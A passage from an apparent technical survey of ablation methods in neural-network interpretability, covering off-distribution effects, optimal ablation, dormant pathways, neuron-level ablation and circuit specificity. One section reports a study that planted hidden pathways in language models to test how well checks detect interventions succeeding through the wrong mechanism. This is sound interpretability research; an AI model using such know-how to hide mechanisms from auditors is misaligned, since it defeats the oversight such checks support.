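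Agreement between zero, mean and resample ablation adds little when they substitute nearly the same value. Many dictionary elements are inactive on most inputs, so their average is close to zero and most resampled values are zero. Element 17,491, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi found active on "the keys", averaged 0.18 on the sentences that GPT-2 small completed correctly. Zero and mean ablation would be almost the same experiment if those sentences were the reference data, and resampling would usually be too.

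When mean and resample ablation use the same reference data, they preserve the same constants, so neither can detect what those constants contribute. If neither method has an effect, researchers learn more from changing the dataset than from adding another method. For instance, they could ablate a head with averages from three-name sentences and again with averages from Mary and John sentences. If only the three-name averages had an effect, that would suggest that the head's output signals to later layers that a name is repeated, and matters little otherwise.

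Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the whole of the chosen activation, so changing the substitute cannot show which part of the activation mattered. If a head's output carries two kinds of information, all three methods can show that the head matters, but the researcher may still attribute the effect to the wrong kind.

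## When does an ablation push a network off distribution?

An internal state is off distribution if the model does not reach it on ordinary inputs. An ablation can create such a state by replacing a feature's value with one that did not occur in training. Later layers respond to the new value as well as to the loss of the old one, and training has not shaped their response to the new value. The behaviour may then fail because of the substituted value rather than the loss of the original.

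### Two small examples

Suppose an activation a is −2 on half of all inputs and +2 on the other half, and the output is s whenever |a| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. In ordinary use, the output is always s, whatever the sign of a. Mean ablation replaces a with its average, 0, a value it never normally takes, so the output becomes 0 on every input. Resampling replaces a with −2 or +2, so the output remains s. A researcher who ran only the mean ablation might wrongly conclude that the output depends on the information in a.

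Suppose that two activations, a and b, are always equal, at −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half. The output is s when they have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. Resampling a alone gives −1 or +1, each an ordinary value of a, but half the time the new value differs from b. That combination is off distribution, and it changes the output from s to 0.

| Treatment of a | Output when \|a\| must exceed 1 | Output when a and b must share a sign |
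|---|---|---|
| None | s | s |
| Replace with its mean, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample a alone | s | s half the time |
| Resample a and b from the same input | – | s |

No replacement value for an ablated activation is safe by definition. Whether a value causes spurious effects in the later layers depends on how they use the activation, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that one can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one neuron in a real network and leaving the rest alone therefore nearly always produces a combination of values that would not otherwise occur.

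Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove geometrically that patching values from one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, the same thing happens for almost any shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take.

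### Choosing the least harmful value

If nearly every ablation is off distribution in this sense, being off distribution is not enough to distinguish good experiments from bad ones. Li and Janson describe two ways a substitute can do harm. Deletion removes information about the particular input. Spoofing gives the model misleading information, which may make it treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with information from other components and make later activations incoherent.

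They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the best prediction would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component normally takes the inserted value on that other input, so spoofing can occur without any unusual activation.

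Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average over x of L( M(x | do(a)), M(x) )

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x | do(a)) is its prediction after the ablation, and L is the KL divergence between them. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other substitute chosen independently of the input can give a lower average L, because a random substitute gives the average of the L values for the constants it draws from, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

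In the example where |a| must exceed 1, the optimal constant could be 2, and the ablation effect would correctly be zero. An optimal constant does not help with the matched pair, because any constant disagrees with b at least half the time. Li and Janson accept that their method reduces spoofing but does not eliminate it.

They tried it on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn. For comparison, they also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent.

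| Method | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. The figures do show that most of the measured harm was avoidable, but the calculation counts a broad range of harm as spoofing. For example, it includes the harm caused when zero ablation removes a constant that later layers rely on, even though nobody has inserted a false signal.

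The choice of ablation method also affected how good Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looked. When everything outside the circuit was ablated with the older methods (mean, resample or counterfactual ablation), a search procedure found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss, which makes the hand-built circuit look badly incomplete. With the newer method, optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the original by only 29%, so the original looks fairly close to the best possible.

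The least harmful value is not necessarily the correct one. Researchers fit it to examples of the task, so it can supply whatever those examples have in common. Optimal ablation therefore tends to miss the same standing contributions as mean ablation. The constant may also be a value that the component never takes.

Optimal ablation searches for the replacement value that best preserves a behaviour, and that value may preserve it through a mechanism that the intact model does not use. Li and Janson list this as a limitation, but think it unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. A large effect under optimal ablation is still better evidence that a component matters than a large effect under zero ablation, since the researcher has looked for a less disruptive replacement. For the same reason, a small effect under optimal ablation is weaker evidence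 that the component does nothing.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two classes of input, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third swaps a learned subspace between two runs. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. Grant and colleagues caution that this difference does not make the conclusions drawn from such methods wrong.

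Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. If the next step multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W, a displacement v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. A later layer may also depend only on the sign of an activation a, so that its exact size doesn't matter. If a is naturally −2 or +2, setting it to 3 would be off distribution but harmless, as long as the output requires only that |a| be above 1.

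Harmful divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a network with three units to show this. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changed the network's answer to A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the answer changed only because the third unit became active. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though the third unit plays no part in that recognition on natural inputs.

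An intervention can also cause a dormant change, which has no effect in the contexts researchers test but alters the answer in others. In an extension of the same network, the altered activation still gave the intended answer A when a context variable was below 0.75. Above 0.75 the answer became C, whereas the unaltered network would not give C until the variable reached 1. An ablation that seems to leave other behaviours intact may likewise have changed them on untested prompts.

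Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim it is supposed to support. García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted a smaller working model, so for them a loss of accuracy is a real drawback even if it comes from unfamiliar states in later layers. The loss becomes an artefact only when someone treats it as evidence of what the intact model was doing.

### Looking for harmful divergence

An obvious check is to measure how unusual the altered activation is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), written for studying models that score other models' answers, does this for activation patching. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average activation, scaled by how much activations naturally vary in each direction. By default, it flags any activation with a distance above 2. It classes a flagged activation as harmless if the patch changes the result by less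 than a tenth of the original difference, and as pernicious otherwise.

Both steps are questionable. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so for a vector of several hundred numbers, almost every natural activation would exceed 2 unless the software rescales the distance. The size of the effect also doesn't identify the mechanism, because moving a component the model uses to an unusual value can have a large effect too.

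Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks on cases where they knew the correct answer. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had two tasks, choosing a verb that agreed with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

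Liu and Chen scored each check by how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. Two measures of how far the edited activation lay from natural ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway often left activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

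Their own test examines the later layers instead. It limits each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as with the matched pair, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better on most of these cases, but scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B.

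In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions with ordinary patching relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was a search for a direction that controlled the answer while avoiding the most obvious candidates. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of that search's successes on verb agreement. The low rates elsewhere are good evidence against the more visible kind of hidden pathway, since the test detected 80–94% of those when Liu and Chen planted them, but almost no evidence against unnatural combinations of ordinary values, of which it detected at most 2.6%.

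These experiments concern patching, where the danger is that the model reaches the right answer through the wrong computation. With ablation, the more common danger is that the substitute value disrupts later layers and the behaviour disappears as a result. The test would need adapting for ablation, because it compares the altered run with natural runs that gave the same answer, and an ablated model may give an answer it never gives naturally.

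When Liu and Chen trained a search procedure to find a direction that would produce the intended pronoun, 81–100% of its successes worked mainly through the more visible kind of planted pathway. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that produces a chosen output, so this result bears directly on it. The result shows that optimisation can readily exploit unused mechanisms if they exist, but not how many of them a normal model contains.

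### Would any disturbance have done the same damage?

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a control that researchers could apply to almost any ablation. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, they left the block's output in place and added the values of Δ in shuffled order. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same point, but has no systematic relation to what the block computed.

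They tried this on MambaVision-T, an image classifier with 12 blocks of the relevant kind, using 50,000 images. Ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbance lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did, so the control can reveal when a block's content matters.

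The difference in MambaVision-T is small partly because each block matters little in that model. Relative to the total damage, content affected accuracy about as much as in Swin-T, another comparison model. Content also mattered a great deal when Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks at once. This lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances of the same size that kept the alignment between blocks. The single-block results therefore show that the damage from ablating one block is poor evidence of what it does, not that the blocks do nothing.

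Although resampled activations come from real images, resampling did more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia's explanation is that resampling typically changes an activation more than mean ablation does. If an activation has variance σ², its typical distance from the mean is σ. The difference between two independent draws has variance 2σ², so its typical size is √2σ, or about 41% more.

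Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015) temporarily inactivated the motor cortex in rats and a region called Nif in songbirds. Both manipulations severely disrupted learned skills, even though animals spontaneously recover the same skills after permanently losing those regions. The researchers first used a drug, but controlling the rats' neurons with light also impaired their performance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, so the rat result did not depend on the drug.

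In the songbirds, silencing Nif disturbed HVC, a region further along the pathway that helps to control song. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC's activity and the birds' singing returned to normal together within days. Otchy and colleagues concluded that a sudden loss of behaviour may reflect disruption of other circuits rather than the function of the silenced one. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that recovery is also ambiguous, because the lost region may never have been directly involved or another region may have compensated for it.

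A network with fixed parameters cannot adjust in this way, so every ablation resembles the sudden silencing. The closest equivalent to recovery would be to train the rest of the network briefly while holding the feature at its substitute value. If the behaviour returned, the later layers might have adapted to the unusual value, or other components might have learned to perform the feature's function.

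### Is "absent" a natural value?

Craver and colleagues' matched interlevel experiments (MIE) require imposed values to overlap with recorded ones, and this matching condition could exclude some of these artefacts. Craver and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, but the condition applies naturally to them. An ablation that sets a feature to a value it never takes does not count towards MIE. Such an ablation may reveal as little about the feature's normal role as poisoning ALML by overstimulation reveals about the worm's response to a touch. The feature may still be a constituent, since MIE is only a sufficient condition.

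This application requires a strict reading of the condition. On a more lenient reading, only the activity that the ablation prevents has to match what researchers record, and the replacement value can be anything. Replacing −2 or +2 with 0 would then meet the condition, even though the 0 causes all the damage. The condition also refers to overlapping "ranges", and 0 lies between −2 and +2. To exclude the artefact, "ranges" has to mean the values that the feature actually takes, not the whole interval between them.

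An inhibition experiment has to turn the feature off, so the strict reading works only if "off" is a value the feature takes naturally. Craver and colleagues mention that recordings have a control condition in which the behaviour isn't triggered, which suggests setting the feature to its value in that condition. For ALML, that value would be the firing rate in an untouched worm, which need not be zero.

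Whether zero is an ordinary value depends on the kind of feature. A sparse dictionary element is inactive on most texts, so it is often zero. An attention head has no such obvious off state, because its attention weights always add up to one and it must attend to something. Li and Janson note that heads may attend to the marker at the beginning of the text when no other token gives a strong signal. The head's output in that situation is a better candidate for "absent" than zero. For a direction in the residual stream, zero may be no more special than any other number, and the direction's value on closely matched control prompts is a more reasonable choice.

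Dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, also teaches later layers to treat zero as a sign that information is missing. Li and Janson point out that this would make zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion. But it would also encourage the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes any one of them harder to identify as important. Retraining a model with dropout also produces a different model from the one researchers set out to explain.

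Even a natural "absent" value can disrupt the later layers when the rest of the run indicates that the feature should be present. In the matched-pair example, resampling a satisfies the matching condition for a but still breaks the output, because the condition applies to one part at a time. Requiring the entire internal state to be natural would rule out nearly every ablation, including harmless ones. A more workable requirement is that the layers after the ablation stay in states they reach on natural runs. Liu and Chen's test approximates this for individual neurons but is much less reliable for combinations.

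## Does an ablation remove only the feature it names?

An ablation can change more than the researcher intended even if it leaves the later layers in familiar states. If the activation it overwrites also carries a second feature, the ablation changes both features, and either change could explain the effect. The ablation is then de facto fat-handed, like the drug that both kills bacteria and lowers fever. Researchers can look for this kind of fat-handedness and reduce it because, unlike the fat-handedness of interventions on a whole behaviour, it isn't inevitable.

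### Overlapping directions

If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, and the network uses two directions of length one, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap, φ₁ᵀφ₂, is 0.6, whereas perpendicular directions would have an overlap of 0. On some input, the network writes five units of the second feature and none of the first, so h = (3, 4). The readings are φ₁ᵀh = 3 and φ₂ᵀh = 5, and the first feature therefore looks active even though the network never wrote it. Zero-ablating the first feature gives:

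h′ = h − (φ₁ᵀh)φ₁ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

φ₂ᵀh′ = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

The second feature has lost 36% of its strength. If a behaviour requires φ₂ᵀh to be at least 4, it disappears, and the researcher will attribute it to the ablated feature, which played no part in producing it.

Ablating one direction changes the reading along any other by the overlap between the two times the amount removed, which here is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Even a small overlap can matter if the ablated feature is strong. With an overlap of 0.1, removing 30 units lowers the other reading by 3. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests because of their emotional tone, makes the same point about steering, where adding a multiple of a refusal direction shifts every readout that is not perpendicular to it.

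A researcher who knows about φ₂ can protect it by moving h only along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to φ₂. This takes h from (3, 4) to (0, 6.25), where the first reading is 0 and the second is still 5. But if the directions of the other features together span the whole space, any change to h alters at least one of their readings, so no edit can protect them all.

### Dictionaries and rescaling

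Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features, but their dictionary elements don't always match single concepts. Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption and duplication among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one element into several more specific ones. An element for legal language might become one for contracts and another for court rulings, and ablating either would remove only part of the concept.

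Absorption has the opposite effect. Training rewards a dictionary for using few elements at a time. If one element stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", the dictionary can use one element instead of two for "snake" by including the first letter in the "snake" element. Ablating the "snake" element then also removes information about spelling, while ablating the S element doesn't remove that information for "snake".

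A dictionary also misses part of each activation, and this missing part is called the error. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. On their prompts, the dictionaries left from 6% of the variance unexplained in the first layer to 53% in a late one. A researcher who replaces an activation with its reconstruction, minus one element, deletes the error along with the element. Li and Subramani avoided this by saving the error from the intact run and adding it back, so that only the chosen element changed. But the saved error may still contain some of the concept, in which case the ablation removes too little.

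Normalisation spreads the effects of an ablation further, because each block first rescales the residual stream by a measure of its size. In the two-number example, the ablation shortened h from 5 to 4. A feature in the direction (0, 1) is perpendicular to φ₁, so its reading is 4 with or without the ablation. But when the next block divides by the length, the reading becomes 0.8 without the ablation and 1 with it, an increase of 25%.

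In a real model the effect is usually much smaller. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the scaling factor hardly varies between inputs in a trained model. Removing a direction that accounts for 1% of the vector's squared length strengthens everything else by about half a percent. Rescaling matters more when researchers remove an unusually strong direction or many components at once.

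### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can appear to control a behaviour even when the network does not use that direction. They studied activation patching along a direction v, which replaces the value of vᵀh in one run with its value from another and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Given a number x, its three hidden units take the values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0.

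Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5. The patch changes the output because it adds half of the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected, to the second unit, which is dormant.

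Zero ablation is just as misleading here. When x = 1, removing the same direction changes the hidden values to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is also 0 for every other input, as it would be if the researcher had ablated the third unit. An ablation can therefore abolish a behaviour by removing a direction that combines an idle unit with a disconnected one.

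Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a trained model, using the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the intended effect on the output. They searched the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after that MLP.

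The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream. At least three quarters of its dimensions are therefore disconnected from the output, and researchers can work out which ones from the weights. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it has no direct effect on where the name mover heads attend.

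| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

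Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole hidden layer slightly *helped* the model give the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the model has learned.

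They got similar results for facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They argue that this explains why a popular method of editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

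Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects are facts about how networks represent things.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test also rejects directions that are plainly correct. In the copying network, the third unit's direction has a disconnected part too, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the output reached only 1.8 instead of 5.

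That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse, but it improves it. The illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8. The test therefore cannot distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one in this network. Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there, although it does not single out the correct direction for rejection.

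Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from trained models. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, since three such components together would change it. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. This is a strong objection to any claim about how models store facts, but it doesn't affect the Mary and John result, for which Makelov and colleagues used new names and sentences.

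Both teams got similar figures for GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues' own search reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The teams disagree mainly about whether an effect counts as a discovery about the model if the model never produces it on its own. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make the illusory direction the correct one. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the MLP's activations and the residual stream.

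*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) agrees with Makelov and colleagues that the network does not itself produce the effect, because patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged. It adds that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while moving the activation no further than an ordinary change of prompt would, so the size of the edit does not reveal the problem. It also compares the 140.7% effect of the residual-stream direction with the 123.6% effect of the whole stream. The direction's effect might be larger because the rest of the stream works against it, or because the search found more influence than the model normally uses.

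Makelov and colleagues have the better case for a claim about constitution, because a pathway that is idle while the model gets from prompt to answer cannot be part of that process. Wu and colleagues' position is more reasonable if researchers only want to know what a model could be made to do.

### Is a single neuron a cleaner target?

Ablating one neuron avoids some of these problems. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Setting the activation to zero removes exactly that contribution, leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged and introduces no reconstruction error.

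Evidence from late 2026 suggests that neurons mix concepts less than researchers had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

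Weak activations seem to matter little in total. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model to zero on every forward pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some have several. If a neuron's description captures its strong activations, it probably captures most of what ablating the neuron removes.

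These findings make single-neuron ablation more precise on any one input, but they don't guarantee that it is selective across inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron contributes one concept, a name, but switching it off everywhere could weaken the model's recall of two unrelated facts. Zeroing a neuron also removes both of its poles, which may have different functions. The vectors that neurons write still overlap, as in GPT-2 small, where 3,072 of them per layer share 768 dimensions.

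A single neuron is also usually too small to account for a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Ablating enough neurons to remove a behaviour therefore brings the side effects of ablating each one.

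### Bottlenecks and double dissociation

Even an ablation that removes exactly one component can mislead, because that component may be a bottleneck that many tasks need. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares a bottleneck to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. The first-layer MLP in GPT-2 small may be such a bottleneck.

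One check is to test a second task. If ablating circuit A harms performance on the Mary and John task but not on a task about comparing numbers, then A is not equally necessary for every task. This result, called a single dissociation, is weak evidence of specificity because the numbers task may just be easier, in which case any moderate damage to the model would leave performance on it intact.

Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs only the first task and damage to B impairs only the second. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because the first task would have to be both more and less fragile than the second.

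With more than two circuits, researchers can extend the comparison to a grid. They ablate each circuit, measure every task, and enter the drop in accuracy. In this invented example, the drops are in percentage points:

| Ablated circuit | Names task | Addition | Colours task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names circuit | **60** | 5 | 8 |
| Addition circuit | 4 | **70** | 6 |
| Colours circuit | 55 | 65 | **58** |

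The names and addition circuits dissociate from each other, since ablating either one mainly impairs its own task. The colours circuit is a bottleneck that other tasks also depend on, but a researcher who tested only the colours task would have missed this and reported a large, apparently successful ablation. *The Neuroscience Lens* criticises most circuit studies for reporting only the effect of ablating each circuit on its own task.

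### How specific are circuits in practice?

Li and Subramani filled in grids of this kind for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions from the ARC benchmark. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B.

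Li and Subramani looked for circuits at two scales. The coarse units were attention heads and whole MLPs (234 to 1,188 per model), and the fine units were individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit. For each of 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept on at least half of the examples.

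They measured three things. Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so it shows how consistent the circuit is. For necessity, they ablated the task's circuit and a random set of other units of the same size and kind, and compared the accuracy on 200 new examples:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

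The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating the other circuits harms the task about as much as ablating its own, as would happen if all the circuits shared a bottleneck. The tests used zero ablation first, then mean ablation, with the averages taken from altered prompts that had a different correct answer.

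| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

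The coarse circuits were consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were far more specific, but they contained only a small part of what mattered on any given example. Switching between zero and mean ablation made little difference. The accuracy drops under the two ablation methods had a correlation of 0.97 for the coarse circuits, whichever search method was used, and correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the neuron circuits.

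The coarse EAP-IG circuits are the best evidence of bottlenecks, since they had a large effect and still showed almost no gap. The RelP circuits had little effect, so they could hardly have been very specific. The two methods also disagreed about which components belong to a task. Their coarse circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

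The composition of the circuits explains much of this. In the two Gemma models, the average EAP-IG circuit for an example contained between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLPs, and removing nearly every MLP would damage almost any task. Too few MLPs remain outside the circuit to form a random set of the same size and kind, so the necessity figures for those models are hard to interpret. But the gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained many more heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

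Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not another's. Ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components did at least as much damage to other tasks as to their own.

Dictionary elements gave much the same results as neurons when Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B. Specificity gaps averaged 28.3% of normal accuracy for dictionary elements and 29.7% for neurons, although the dictionary circuits had only about a tenth as many units. In the Mary and John task, ablating all 256 elements in its circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the elements that mattered most on each example made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared elements encode the sentence template, while the elements that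 pick out the name differ from one example to the next. If so, no fixed set of these elements constitutes the behaviour in general, even if some set does on each run.

A component can be a constituent of a behaviour without being specific to it. The motor neurons that drive the roundworm backwards after a touch are part of its retreat, even though they also drive it backwards when it reverses for other reasons. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general-purpose operations that are reused across many tasks. A component that fails the double dissociation could therefore be either a shared working part or a background condition, and the grid cannot show which. Passing at least shows that a component is not a general bottleneck for the tasks tested.

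The choice of comparison tasks matters. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits overlapped substantially only for the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. Someone who ablates a supposed deception feature would learn little from finding that the model can still add. A harder test would use tasks that require most of the same abilities as deception, such as honestly explaining why another person holds a false belief.

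## What does it show when an ablation has no effect?

If an ablation removes exactly the intended feature and the behaviour doesn't change, the feature may play no part in the behaviour, or something else may have done the same job. Craver and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the kidneys. Normally both kidneys regulate the concentration of salts in the blood, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, so blood tests show no change unless the body is under strain. It would be wrong to conclude that the missing kidney had been doing nothing.

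A network can have the same structure. Suppose that two activations, a and b, are both 1, and that the output is the larger of the two. Zero-ablating a leaves the output at 1, and so does zero-ablating b, but ablating both brings it down to 0. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called the interaction:

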